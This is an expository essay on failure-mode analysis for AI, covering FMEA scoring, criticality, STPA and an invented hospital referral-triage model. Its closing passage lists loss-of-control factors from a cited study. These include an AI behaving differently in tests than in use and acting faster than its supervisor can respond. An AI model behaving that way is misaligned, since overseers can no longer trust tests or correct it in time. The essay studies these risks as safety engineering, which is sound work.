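# Failure-mode analysis for AI systems: specifying harms and assigning responsibility

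## How safety engineers describe failure and harm

Failure-mode analysis is the practice of working out in advance how a system could fail, what could cause each failure and what damage would follow. It is part of safety engineering, which is applied to aircraft, nuclear plants and chemical works, and AI researchers have recently adopted many of the field's methods. Investigators and courts can also use the analysis after an accident to determine who could have prevented it.

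AI researchers have been less careful with the vocabulary. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) criticizes AI papers for often using "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, although the fields that the words come from distinguish them. Such distinctions matter because an analyst who confuses a danger with a breakdown will look for dangers only where something can break, and many accidents start elsewhere.

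### From cause to harm

The chain ends in harm. *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. That definition covers a crushed hand or a poisoned river but not a biased system refusing someone a job, so an analysis of AI needs to define harm more widely, as injury or loss to people, property, rights or the environment.

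How broadly to define loss matters because the analysis will leave out any loss the definition excludes. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, on this point. Some of that work counts only catastrophes, with thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with a badly specified goal then becomes a hazard only when the damage would pass the threshold, and who decides.

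ISO/IEC define a hazard as a "potential source of harm". *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) gives hot surfaces, sharp edges and heavy loads as examples, and adds that they can cause harm only when a person is within reach. Software has no physical hazards of this kind, so a more useful definition for AI is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), which applies the hazard analysis method STPA to advanced models, uses nearly the same words. For example, a car that follows another too closely is in a hazardous state whether or not the driver in front brakes.

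Electropedia, an online dictionary of engineering terms, defines a failure as a "loss of ability to perform as required" (*failure*, 2015). A failure mode is the specific way in which a component or function departs from what it should do. Electropedia gives the examples of a valve that does not open and a software timer that runs out too early. A person doing the wrong thing or omitting the right one also counts as a failure mode. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, *AgentDoG* (2026) lists failure modes such as trusting a tool's output without checking it.

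A cause is an event or condition that can produce a failure mode. According to Electropedia's *failure cause* (2024), it can originate at any stage from specification to maintenance, so a valve may stick because of something written in its specification years earlier. An effect is a consequence of the failure, and Electropedia's *failure effect* (2015) includes consequences both inside and outside the failed item.

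A safeguard is anything that prevents a failure, detects it or limits its effects. ISO/IEC prefer the term "risk reduction measure", where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. They rank these measures in order of preference. Designers should first change the product to remove the hazard or reduce the risk. Where that is not reasonably possible, they should add guards and protective devices. Information for users comes last and may not replace the other two. The measures are ranked this way because a design change tends to keep working, while guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. A safeguard need not target a particular cause. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, observe that a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has predicted every way it might sink.

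### An invented hospital

An invented example shows how the terms fit together. A hospital receives referral letters from family doctors. A machine-learning model reads each letter and marks it urgent or routine, which determines the queue it joins. A clinician reviews the marks and can change them. The hospital's managers set the staffing, which determines how much time the clinician has for each letter. A software company built the tool on another developer's general language model, and a health regulator approved the tool for this use.

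| Link in the chain | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|
| Cause | The company's training data contained few letters about a rare cancer |
| Failure mode | The model marks an urgent letter routine |
| Effect | The letter joins the routine queue |
| Hazard | A patient who needs prompt care is waiting in the routine queue, and nobody is due to read the letter again |
| Harm | The disease advances before a specialist sees the patient |
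| Safeguard | The clinician reviews the mark before the letter joins a queue |

The chain can stop early if the clinician corrects the mark or a worried family doctor calls. It can also start outside the model. For example, a scanner that drops the second page of a letter can leave the same patient in the same queue.

### When every part works as specified

Most people think of accidents as the result of something breaking, as when a faulty scanner drops pages. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls these component failure accidents and distinguishes them from accidents in which nothing breaks. Her main example in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which were normal and which engineers expected. The onboard software interpreted the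 signals as a landing, as its requirements specified, and shut off the descent engines. The lander crashed because its designers had overlooked how the legs and software would interact, even though both had worked.

Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. More reliable parts would not have prevented it. A backup computer running the same software would also have switched off the engines.

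A part fails only when it does not meet a stated or assumed requirement. Leveson points out that if a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, we would not say that the brakes failed, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. Reliability, the probability that a thing meets its requirements over time and under given conditions, is therefore a different property from safety. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxins, and human operators can be unreliable but safe, as when they ignore a procedure that would have led to an accident. Leveson adds that operators who depart from procedure earn praise when things turn out well and punishment when they do not.

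The Mars mission did fail, and so, in the ordinary sense of the word, did the people who wrote the requirements. The dictionary definition of a cause includes circumstances that arise during specification, which would cover their work. But an analyst who checks the parts one at a time will not find this kind of failure, because each part would pass.

### Why machine learning makes this harder

The lander's engineers could at least compare the software with written requirements, but nobody writes down a learned model's correct output for every input. According to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify how a machine-learning component should function, and since no one can collect data for every possible combination of inputs, "this specification will always be incomplete". When an input falls between the examples in the data,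 safety depends on the assumption that the model's output will fall between the outputs for those examples. Khlaaf makes the related point that engineers' decisions about how a model learns do not determine what it learns.

The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. They also describe a common problem in medicine, when a hospital adopts an imaging system trained on data from a university hospital. If the new hospital serves mostly veterans or rural patients, cases that were rare in the training data become common, and the error rate rises even though the software hasn't changed.

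*AI Hazard Management* (2023) offers a simple test for failure in a classifier, under which every misclassification violates the intended function, but it acknowledges that the intended function might be more complex. Suppose the invented hospital's contract with the software company requires the model to agree with experienced clinicians on most letters. A model that meets the contract will still mark some urgent letters as routine, and each of those errors is a failure for the patient but not under the contract.

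Carmakers have separate standards for risks that arise with and without a fault. ISO 26262 ties a hazard to a malfunction, as *AI Hazard Management* reports. ISO 21448 covers unreasonable risk that arises without a fault, because a function is inadequate, its performance is limited or people misuse it in foreseeable ways. In *此安全非彼安全*, a proposal on how Chinese engineers should translate "safety" and "security", Zhao (2026) gives the example of a vehicle's perception system that has no random hardware fault but still creates a safety risk because its performance is limited.

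Khlaaf also argues that a system that does everything its makers intended can still be unsafe, because the harm may come from the intention. In Khlaaf's example, an automated car is required to get into the right lane for a coming turn. A separate safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. The first requirement describes what the car is for, while the second protects everyone else. In Khlaaf's view, AI developers who treat a system as safe because it meets its intent have left out the second kind of requirement.

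### Designers, operators and regulators

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that safety can only be understood at the level of a whole system, which includes the model, the software that runs it, the people who use it and the aims of their organisation. Different organisations or people control these components. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving AI and children, notes that failures can enter during data collection, model development, product design, deployment or later operation, and one organisation seldom does all of that work.

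Designers build the system. For an AI product, they often include the developer of the underlying model and the company that turns it into a product, and neither sees the whole system. Khlaaf argues that a general-purpose model needs a separate risk assessment for each intended use. In the invented hospital, the model's developer may never have considered referral letters, while the software company focuses on them but cannot inspect the model's original training.

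Operators run or use the system. The hospital's managers and the clinician are both operators, but the clinician can correct a mark, while only the managers can hire a second clinician. The human reviewer's role also needs to be defined. Khlaaf lists roles that a "human in the loop" might fill, from correcting the system to being a "warm body", and warns that vagueness about the role hides the risks that come with it. A hospital that has not decided which role it wants its clinician to fill cannot judge how effective the safeguard is.

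Regulators are the public bodies that set and enforce the rules. Leveson says responsibility for safety is moving from individuals to government because individuals can no longer control the risks around them. For example, a patient cannot inspect the model that sorts the letters.

The groups overlap, since a hospital that retrains the model on its own letters becomes a designer too. Medical devices already have a partial division of labour. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019) gives the manufacturer a process for identifying hazards, controlling the risks and monitoring whether the controls work. The manufacturer must set its own criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard fixes no levels. The standard does not cover decisions to use a device in a particular clinical procedure, some of which only a qualified practitioner can make.

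*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a rough rule for assigning responsibility when a machine does damage. People typically hold the operator responsible if the machine worked as specified, and sometimes the manufacturer if it did not. The rule works well enough when a faulty update makes the model skip half of each letter. But suppose the model in the invented hospital makes no more errors than its contract allows. The clinician reviews every letter in the time available, the managers follow the supplier's advice on staffing, and the regulator approved the tool on the understanding that a clinician would check its output. An urgent letter is still missed. Under the rule, the operator is responsible, and in practice that probably means the clinician, who had the least say in how these arrangements were combined. To guard against that outcome, *What's my role?* (2024) proposes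 setting out the roles and potential liability of everyone with safety-related tasks early in the system's life.

It can be hard to assign responsibility from a list of failure modes because several parties might have prevented the same failure. Any such list for the hospital would include "model marks urgent letter routine". The company might have prevented that failure with better data, the managers might have caught it with more staff, and the regulator might have insisted on either. The link between a failure and a harm also needs care. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* pairs the two to record that they appeared in the same incident, and does not claim that one caused the other. What, then, can we learn from a list of failure modes about who must prevent a harm and who answers for it, in court or in the eyes of the people who suffered it?

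## Working forward from each failure: failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers usually produce such a list by failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). They take a system's parts or functions one at a time, write down how each could fail, and trace each failure forward to its effects. They record this in a worksheet with a row for each failure mode. In most modern versions, they also record who will take any action a row requires, so the worksheet partly specifies who must prevent what.

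*AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to MIL-P-1629, a US military procedure of 1949. The procedure's best-known successor is MIL-STD-1629A, the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The department applied this standard to the weapons and equipment it bought but excluded software. The standard was withdrawn in August 1998 without a replacement, according to the catalogue entry *MIL-STD-1629 Revision A* (1980).

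By then the method had spread. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) credits Ford with bringing it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals and makers of medical products now use it too. The current international standard is the 2018 edition of IEC 60812. Carmakers also have a 2019 handbook from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) in North America and the German industry association VDA. Before the handbook, suppliers had to prepare separate analyses for American and German customers. SAE International (2021), an engineering society, included material from the handbook in its FMEA standard, J1739.

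### The worksheet, column by column

The first columns identify an item and its function. The Department of Defense let analysts start either from the hardware, listing each part, or from the functions, listing each output. An analyst of AI usually has to start from functions, because a learned model consists of many numerical weights and no single weight recognises a rare cancer.

Analysts next identify each function's failure modes, the ways it could fail. The department gave them a checklist: the function starts too early, does not start on time, works intermittently, does not stop on time, loses its output or produces degraded output. This list suits a pump better than a classifier, because nearly all of a classifier's mistakes would count as degraded output. Northwestern University's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis*, a chapter for engineering students, adds questions about people,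 such as what mistakes users might make at each step. Its sample worksheet for a baby monitor includes a child pulling on the power cord, with strangulation as a possible effect.

What counts as a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the level of the analysis. In a row that Younus and colleagues adapt from the 2019 handbook, the cause is that a small part inside a car's window motor bends. The failure mode is that the motor's switching system sometimes connects the wrong coils, and the effect is that the motor turns too slowly and weakly. An engineer analysing the whole door would enter the weak motor as the failure mode. The same shift happens when an AI product passes from one organisation to another. In the invented hospital, the software company's worksheet might end at a wrong mark on a letter, while the hospital's would begin there and continue to the effect on the patient.

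Further columns record the safeguards already in place. The 1980 standard has one column for how an operator would discover the failure and another for "compensating provisions", which can be design features (such as a backup) or operator actions. Analysts also had to consider what would happen if the operator responded wrongly.

The team then scores each row from 1 to 10 on three scales. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise, and detection is how likely people are to miss the problem, so a high detection score is bad news. The product of the three is the risk priority number (RPN), which runs from 1 to 1,000. Here are two rows for the invented hospital, turned on their side:

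| Column | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Model sorts letters by urgency | Model sorts letters by urgency |
| Failure mode | Urgent letter marked routine | Routine letter marked urgent |
| Cause | Few training letters about a rare cancer | Model overreacts to alarming words |
| Effect | Patient waits too long and the disease advances | Patient takes an urgent appointment without needing it |
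| Present safeguard | Clinician's quick review | Clinician's quick review |
| Severity, occurrence, detection | 9, 4, 7 | 3, 8, 5 |
| RPN | 252 | 120 |
| Action | Clinician reads routine-marked letters in full | None yet |
| Person and due date | Outpatient manager, 1 March | None |
| RPN after action | 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 | 120 |

The dangerous failure initially has an RPN of 252, compared with 120 for the nuisance. The fuller review cuts the dangerous failure's detection score from 7 to 3, which lowers its RPN to 108. The nuisance now ranks first, even though the model makes as many errors as before and an undetected error is just as dangerous.

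### Why the nuisance outranks the danger

Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ordinal, meaning that they rank outcomes without measuring the distance between them. On the scale in Mississippi State University's *PFMEA Severity Occurence Detection Criteria*, a severity of 2 or 3 means that the customer is slightly annoyed. A 9 is far worse, but not necessarily three times as bad as a 3. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), a study of FMEA in English hospitals, concludes that multiplying such scores is mathematically flawed.

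Renumbering the severity levels exposes the flaw, because it can reverse the ranking. Suppose the invented hospital renumbers its ten levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. The levels stay in the same order, and nobody has changed their mind about any outcome, but level 9 becomes 256 and level 3 becomes 4. After the fuller review, the dangerous row now scores 256 × 4 × 3 = 3,072 and the nuisance scores 4 × 8 × 5 = 160, which reverses their ranking even though only the severity numbers changed.

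Shebl and colleagues also report four objections by an earlier critic, Bowles. Only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as RPNs, and the gaps between them are uneven, since the highest is 1,000 and the next is 900. Very different failures can have the same RPN. Twenty-four combinations of scores give 120, including those for the hospital's nuisance and a life-threatening failure scored 10, 6 and 2. A one-point rise in severity adds 64 to the RPN when the other two scores are both 8, but only 24 when they are 3 and 8. To compare two RPNs properly, a team would also have to know how many points on one scale equal a point on another.

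Practitioners knew at least some of this. AIAG (2008) had already suggested that teams should not rely mainly on the RPN to assess risk. Quality Digest (2020) describes an older rule that put any severity of 9 or 10 in a "legal zone", which required attention whatever the RPN. A hospital that followed the rule would have kept working on its missed urgent letters.

The 2019 handbook went further and replaced the RPN with a rating called Action Priority, as VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) explains. The team looks up its three scores in a table, which gives the most weight to severity, less to occurrence and the least to detection. A High rating obliges the team to act or to write down a strong reason why the present safeguards are enough. Medium means that it should do one or the other, and Low leaves the choice to the team. Barsalou's condensed version of the table gives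 these ratings for the invented rows:

| Failure mode | Scores | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent letter marked routine | 9, 4, 7 | 252 | High |
| The same, with the fuller review | 9, 4, 3 | 108 | High |
| Routine letter marked urgent | 3, 8, 5 | 120 | Medium |
| Urgent letter marked routine, with the fuller review and slightly better training data | 9, 3, 3 | 81 | Low |

The first three ratings are sensible. The last is less reassuring, because lowering the occurrence score by one point changes a dangerous failure's rating from High to Low. A lookup table avoids the false arithmetic, but its abrupt changes give a team that wants to finish a row a reason to argue for a 3 instead of a 4. Barsalou notes that the rating gives the priority of an action and does not measure the level of risk.

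Barsalou also compared the two systems on 10,000 simulated combinations of scores. Of these, 5,141 had an RPN of 100 or more, a common though criticized threshold for action, and 3,199 had a High rating, which also calls for action. The RPN threshold would have missed 249 of the High combinations. The simulation spread the scores evenly from 1 to 10, which is rare in real worksheets, so the results describe the two scoring systems but cannot predict any company's workload.

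Neither system helps when failures combine. The Department of Defense told analysts to treat each failure as the only one in the system, with exceptions for failures that nobody could detect and for safety devices. In the invented hospital, the severity of 3 for a routine letter marked urgent is right only if the urgent queue has room. If the model makes this mistake often enough, the queue fills up and patients with cancer wait behind patients with minor complaints, a harm that doesn't appear in any single row.

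### Criticality and the missing failure rates

The 1980 standard has a different way of ranking failures, called criticality analysis. IEEE's *Failure Mode Effect & Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* describes it as an extension of FMEA that combines the probability of each failure mode with the severity of its end effect. Where data exist, it uses rates and probabilities instead of ordinal scores, and those can meaningfully enter a product. The criticality number of a failure mode is

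Cₘ = β × α × λₚ × t

where

- λₚ is the part's failure rate, usually in failures per million hours;
- α is the share of the part's failures that take this particular form, so that the shares for all its failure modes add up to one;
- β is the probability that the failure mode, once it happens, leads to the loss in question;
- t is the operating time, in hours or cycles.

An item's criticality number, Cᵣ, is the sum of Cₘ for all of its failure modes in one severity category. The standard has four categories, from "catastrophic", which covers death or the loss of a weapon system, to "minor", which covers unscheduled repairs.

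The department's worked example starts with a part that fails 0.10 times per million hours under reference conditions. Multiplying by factors for application (1.5), environment (40) and quality (1.2) raises the rate to 7.2. Two of the part's failure modes are in the "critical" category, the level just below catastrophic, and account for 30% and 20% of its failures. With β at 0.5 and a one-hour mission, their criticality numbers are 0.5 × 0.3 × 7.2 = 1.08 and 0.5 × 0.2 × 7.2 = 0.72, which add up to 1.80 expected losses per million missions. The other half of the failures are in the minor category, and the analyst counts them separately.

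The result looks more exact than it is because β is the analyst's judgment and α may be too. The department advised using the numbers only to set relative priorities.

For AI, the main obstacle is estimating the failure rate, λₚ. Military engineers took failure rates for electronic parts from a handbook, MIL-HDBK-217, or from tests and field records of similar equipment. They could do this because the same kinds of parts had been used in many machines. A new AI model has no such record, and an update can make an existing model's record obsolete. Younus and colleagues warn that without a failure history, identifying failure modes, causes and effects becomes speculative.

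A model's error rate also depends on its inputs. The military example multiplies the base rate by 40 for a harsh environment, using a factor from published tables. No such table exists for moving a letter-sorting model from a city hospital to a rural one. A model's errors also don't arrive at random over time, as the failures of worn parts roughly do. If the invented model misreads one letter of a certain kind, it may misread every letter of that kind from the first day onward.

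Counting the errors is hard too. To learn how many urgent letters the model has marked routine, someone has to reread the routine pile. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one urgent letter in a thousand takes about 3,000 urgent letters without a miss, and a hospital may see only a handful of letters a year about a rare cancer. The standard's fallback for missing data is to sort failure modes into five bands of likelihood, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely", and plot them against severity. Analysts of AI will often have to use this method, which relies on judgment, so they may disagree about how likely a failure is.

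### Two teams, one process

Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009), in *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, tested how much the result depends on who does the analysis. They recruited one multidisciplinary group in each of two hospitals in the same National Health Service trust, and both groups analysed the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The groups divided the process into similar steps, from starting treatment to stopping or continuing it. Each group listed 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Their scores also differed markedly, so the two groups would have spent the trust's money on different problems.

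Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two catches, and the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how many failures both groups missed. If the groups had worked independently and every failure had been equally easy to find, the total would be about 50 × 50 ÷ 17, or 147, compared with 83 on the two lists combined. The true total is probably higher, because both groups will have found the more obvious failures. It could also be lower, if the groups described some of the same failures in different words.

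In a 2012 study, Shebl and colleagues compared the worksheets with three years of reports in the trust's incident database, where 22 incidents were relevant. Nine were of kinds that neither group had listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. Staff do not report every error, so the database cannot be used to determine how often each failure happens or whether the groups' much higher frequency scores were wrong. But the groups would have found the omitted doses if they had searched their own trust's database.

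This is thin evidence about FMEA in general, because it covers two groups and one process, and only 14 of the 70 people invited took part. Experienced risk engineers might agree more often. Still, *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?* (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber, 2012) found little other research on whether the method works in healthcare. It cites a comparison by Ashley and Armitage in which one team scored the same failures twice, once by averaging individual scores and once by discussion, and got different priorities.

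The analysis also takes a lot of staff time. Based on published accounts, Dean Franklin and colleagues estimate that it typically takes 96 hours, with eight people attending eight meetings of an hour and a half. They would keep the process map, which matched what a researcher saw on the wards, but stop using the scores as the sole basis for priorities. The invented hospital would then spend less time deciding whether the detection score is 3 or 4, and more time reading old complaints about late referrals.

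### Drafts by language models

Those 96 hours are a good reason to ask a language model for a first draft. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that some vendors and consultants promise to cut certification work by 60 to 80 percent, and it summarizes studies of how well models do at hazard analysis. Diemert and Weber found that 64% of a model's responses contained useful information. Qi and colleagues tried four models on a hazard and operability study, a method from the process industries, and found that between 19% and 37% of the scenarios were valid. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA. Collier and colleagues found models adequate at coming up with hazards but poor at quantitative risk assessment, which is a reason not to let them fill in the scores.

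Some of these tests used models that are now years old, so the error rates are probably out of date. Siddique's main concern would still apply to better models, because it is about how a plausible draft affects its reviewer. An engineer who begins with a draft tends to think in its categories, spends most of the available time checking its rows, and starts to doubt hazards that it omits. Managers also shorten the schedule because they see a draft appear in minutes.

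In Siddique's example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI alone finds 65%. If the engineer were just as effective at finding the hazards the AI missed, the two would find about 95% together. But suppose the categories in the AI's draft lead the engineer to consider only 80% of the possible failures, 30% of the engineer's effort goes to independent search, 70% of the findings that contradict the draft are kept, and the engineer has 60% of the usual time. The chance of catching a hazard that the AI missed then falls to 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 9%. Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09, or 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

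By the same method, Siddique calculates 90% when the engineer finishes an analysis and then asks the AI to look for gaps, 88% when people and AI work separately and merge their lists, and 84% when the AI only handles formatting and similar chores.

These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the 88% assumes three human analysts and the 68% assumes one reviewer. With a single analyst, Siddique's formula for separate work gives 84%, slightly below the figure for the engineer alone. Three reviewers of an AI draft would reach 73%.

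The argument also assumes that the AI is the weaker partner. Under Siddique's formula, starting from a draft does no harm once the AI alone finds about 84% of the hazards. (The paper gives 74%, which does not satisfy its own equation.) A strong enough model could exceed that threshold, but a company would struggle to prove it because nobody has a complete list of hazards to test it against. As evidence of the effect, Siddique cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. Consultants are not safety engineers, but the result makes the concern reasonable.

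A team loses little by writing its own rows before it looks at a model's. The antibiotic study suggests that the model's list could still be useful, because a second team found 33 failures that the first had missed. Siddique also advises assessors to ask how a team produced its worksheet, because one full of lightly edited AI suggestions can look identical to one that engineers thought through. Younus and colleagues favour combining language models with ontologies (formal descriptions of a system's functions and failures), partly so that people can trace and check the reasoning.

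### The name in the row

The last columns of a current-style worksheet are for actions. According to VDA QMC, the handbook's sixth step includes assigning responsibilities and deadlines and confirming that the actions worked. Barsalou describes entries for the person responsible, the due date, the action's status, what the person did and when, and the new scores. The sheet's header names whoever is responsible for the whole analysis.

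Not every version has these columns. Northwestern's baby monitor analysis lists an action for each failure but doesn't name anyone to carry it out. The 1980 standard has no column for the person responsible either, but it required the contractor to carry out every recommendation or document the reason for not doing so. When designers could not remove a failure mode in the two worst categories, the contractor also had to justify accepting the design, with evidence from its features, tests, inspections and the history of similar designs.

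The outpatient manager in the invented hospital has until 1 March to arrange the fuller review. Suppose the row is still open in June, and a patient comes to harm after the model marks an urgent letter routine. The worksheet is then strong evidence that the hospital knew of this failure mode, thought it dangerous and made one person responsible for dealing with it. It does not show that the manager could have arranged the review. The finance director may have refused to pay for the clinician's extra hours, in which case someone not named in the row made the important decision. The open row also does not show that the missing review caused the harm, since a clinician with more time might still have misread the letter.

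Even after a row is closed, the new detection score of 3 is a prediction until someone counts how many wrong marks the clinician catches. If a team decides to take no action on a row, its risk and Action Priority stay the same, according to AIAG and VDA's *AIAG & VDA FMEA ハンドブック* (2020), a list of corrections to the handbook.

Teams can assign work less openly through the safeguard columns. The software company might enter "clinician reviews every mark" in its worksheet and give itself a better detection score, without asking whether the hospital's clinician has time to read the letters. This lowers the company's risk on paper and gives the clinician a task in a document the hospital may never have seen. The 2019 handbook calls for customers and suppliers to work together on the analysis, which would give the hospital a chance to object. Unless the hospital agrees or a rule binds it, the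 entry records only what the company hopes the clinician will do.

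## When nothing breaks: analysing control and feedback

In the invented hospital, the software company's reliance on the clinician could harm a patient without any part breaking. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such dangers. Analysts draw a diagram of who gives instructions to whom and what each learns about the results, then look for instructions that would be unsafe.

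The method, STPA, comes from Nancy Leveson's model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In this model, people keep a system safe by enforcing constraints on its behaviour, and accidents happen when they fail to enforce them. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of air traffic. If every airline chose its own routes and times, too many aircraft might try to land at Heathrow at five o'clock, even though none of them was faulty. Air traffic controllers prevent this by keeping aircraft a minimum distance apart. In STAMP, a broken part is only one of several reasons why a constraint might not hold.

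FMEA and fault trees divide a system into parts or events and study them separately. Leveson and Thomas accept that this works when parts behave the same way together as they do alone and no feedback loops connect them. Those assumptions were close enough to true for older electromechanical machines, but they often don't hold for systems that contain software and people.

The handbook has a small example from the University of Graz, where the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, though the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left this out. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and for longer. The best repair was to fix the feedback, but if the university had looked only at the parts, it might have bought stronger pedals or blamed the pilots.

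Engineers can enforce constraints through design, but regulators, insurers, courts and managers enforce them too. STPA therefore treats both hospital managers and software as controllers that give commands and need information.

### The four steps

Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A loss can involve anything the people affected value, including privacy or reputation. Hazards must describe the whole system, so "the model misreads a letter" is a cause and does not belong on the list. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards.

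The main hazard in the invented hospital is an urgent patient waiting unnoticed in the routine queue. Analysts restate each hazard as a constraint that rules it out, in this case that no urgent patient may wait unnoticed in that queue. They can add a second constraint in case the first is violated, for example that someone must find the patient within a week.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram with the controllers that have the most authority at the top. Arrows pointing down are commands and arrows pointing up are feedback. An arrow means only that someone can send a command, since people may ignore it. For the invented hospital, the diagram would contain roughly this:

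| Controller | Commands | Feedback it gets | Feedback it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulator | Approves the tool and sets conditions for its use | The company's test results | How many wrong marks clinicians catch |
| Software company | Trains, adjusts and updates the model | Marks that clinicians changed | Wrong marks that clinicians accepted |
| Hospital managers | Set the clinician's hours and duties | Number of letters reviewed each week | How many wrong marks get past the review |
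| Clinician | Confirms or changes each mark | The letter and the model's mark | What later happened to the patient |

The last column is nearly the same in every row. The specialist who eventually sees the patient knows that the letter was urgent, but no arrow runs from the specialist to anyone who could change the arrangements. An analyst can notice this missing feedback before considering any failures.

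In the third step, analysts examine each command and ask when it would be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas say that there are only four ways, shown here with one instance of each from the invented hospital:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Controller | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Not giving a command that is needed | Clinician | Does not change the mark when the model has marked an urgent letter routine |
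| Giving a command that creates a hazard | Hospital managers | Move the clinician to another clinic while letters are waiting for review |
| Giving a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | Health regulator | Approves the tool before anyone has measured how many wrong marks clinicians catch |
| Stopping a command too soon or continuing it too long | Software company | Lifts a ban on marking children's letters before testing the model on them |

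Each entry has to include the circumstances that make the command unsafe. Moving the clinician, for example, is harmless on a day without letters. Reversing the entry gives a rule for a particular controller, such as "managers must not move the clinician while letters are waiting". An FMEA of the model would be unlikely to produce that rule, or the rule that the regulator must wait for evidence about the review.

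In an FMEA, the company can improve its detection score by citing the clinician as a safeguard. But in STPA, Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe command even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case. The resulting list is long and has no probabilities, so analysts can rank the entries only by the losses they lead to. This gives a busy hospital little help in deciding what to fix first.

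The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might have no effect. A controller may be faulty, follow a bad procedure, obey an unsafe command from above or misjudge the situation. In one of the handbook's scenarios, an aircraft's automatic brakes stay off after landing because the wheel sensors briefly read zero during a skid. The software wrongly takes this accurate reading to mean that the aircraft has stopped.

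The managers in the invented hospital could make the same kind of mistake if they saw the clinician reviewing more letters every week and concluded that there was time to spare, when the clinician had started to skim. The regulator's scenario involves a flawed procedure, because its approval rules require tests of the model alone. A safe command can also fail to take effect, for instance if the clinician changes a mark to urgent after the booking system has sent a routine appointment.

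### Applying the method to AI

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems: a Dutch system that warns of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) in premature babies, Canadian software that learns how much insulin to give a patient with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. The resulting guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), keeps STPA's four steps but widens them. The losses it covers include loss of privacy and creativity as well as injury. Its diagrams include how people collect data and build a model, because developers have more control over those choices than over what the model learns.

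PHASE also lets a component move within the diagram. The sepsis warning system is nominally an aid to doctors, but it constrains their decisions, and so acts as a controller, if a hospital makes its use compulsory. The model in the invented hospital would also become a controller if managers told the clinician to accept its marks unless they were obviously wrong.

The causes that Rismani and colleagues found were often organisational. Developers trained models on datasets that other teams had collected earlier, and had no way to report problems back to them. Users misunderstood what a system could do. Retraining, updates and new uses changed a system faster than people changed its safeguards. The 2018 handbook already lists procedures that become inadequate as a system changes, so this last cause is not unique to AI, although Rismani and colleagues say it is. It is probably more common with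 AI, because developers update models so often.

The three cases are evidence that analysts can use STPA on AI, but they do not show that it works better than other methods, because the study did not test any others. The lead author's access also varied, from a single preliminary meeting about the sepsis system to eight months of regular meetings about the insulin software.

Two later papers used STPA to study how people might lose control of AI systems. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, examined the simplest possible arrangement, in which a person supervises a system that contains an AI. They went round the loop and listed what could go wrong at each point:

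- Regulators may fall behind the technology or fail to agree, so that the supervisor has no adequate constraints to enforce.
- An organisation may depend on the AI too heavily to switch it off, even when its staff know they should.
- Officials may relax the rules after a period without accidents, when they have only been lucky.
- The supervisor may overestimate or underestimate the AI, or trust tests in which it behaved differently from how it behaves in use.
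- The AI may act faster than the supervisor can respond.

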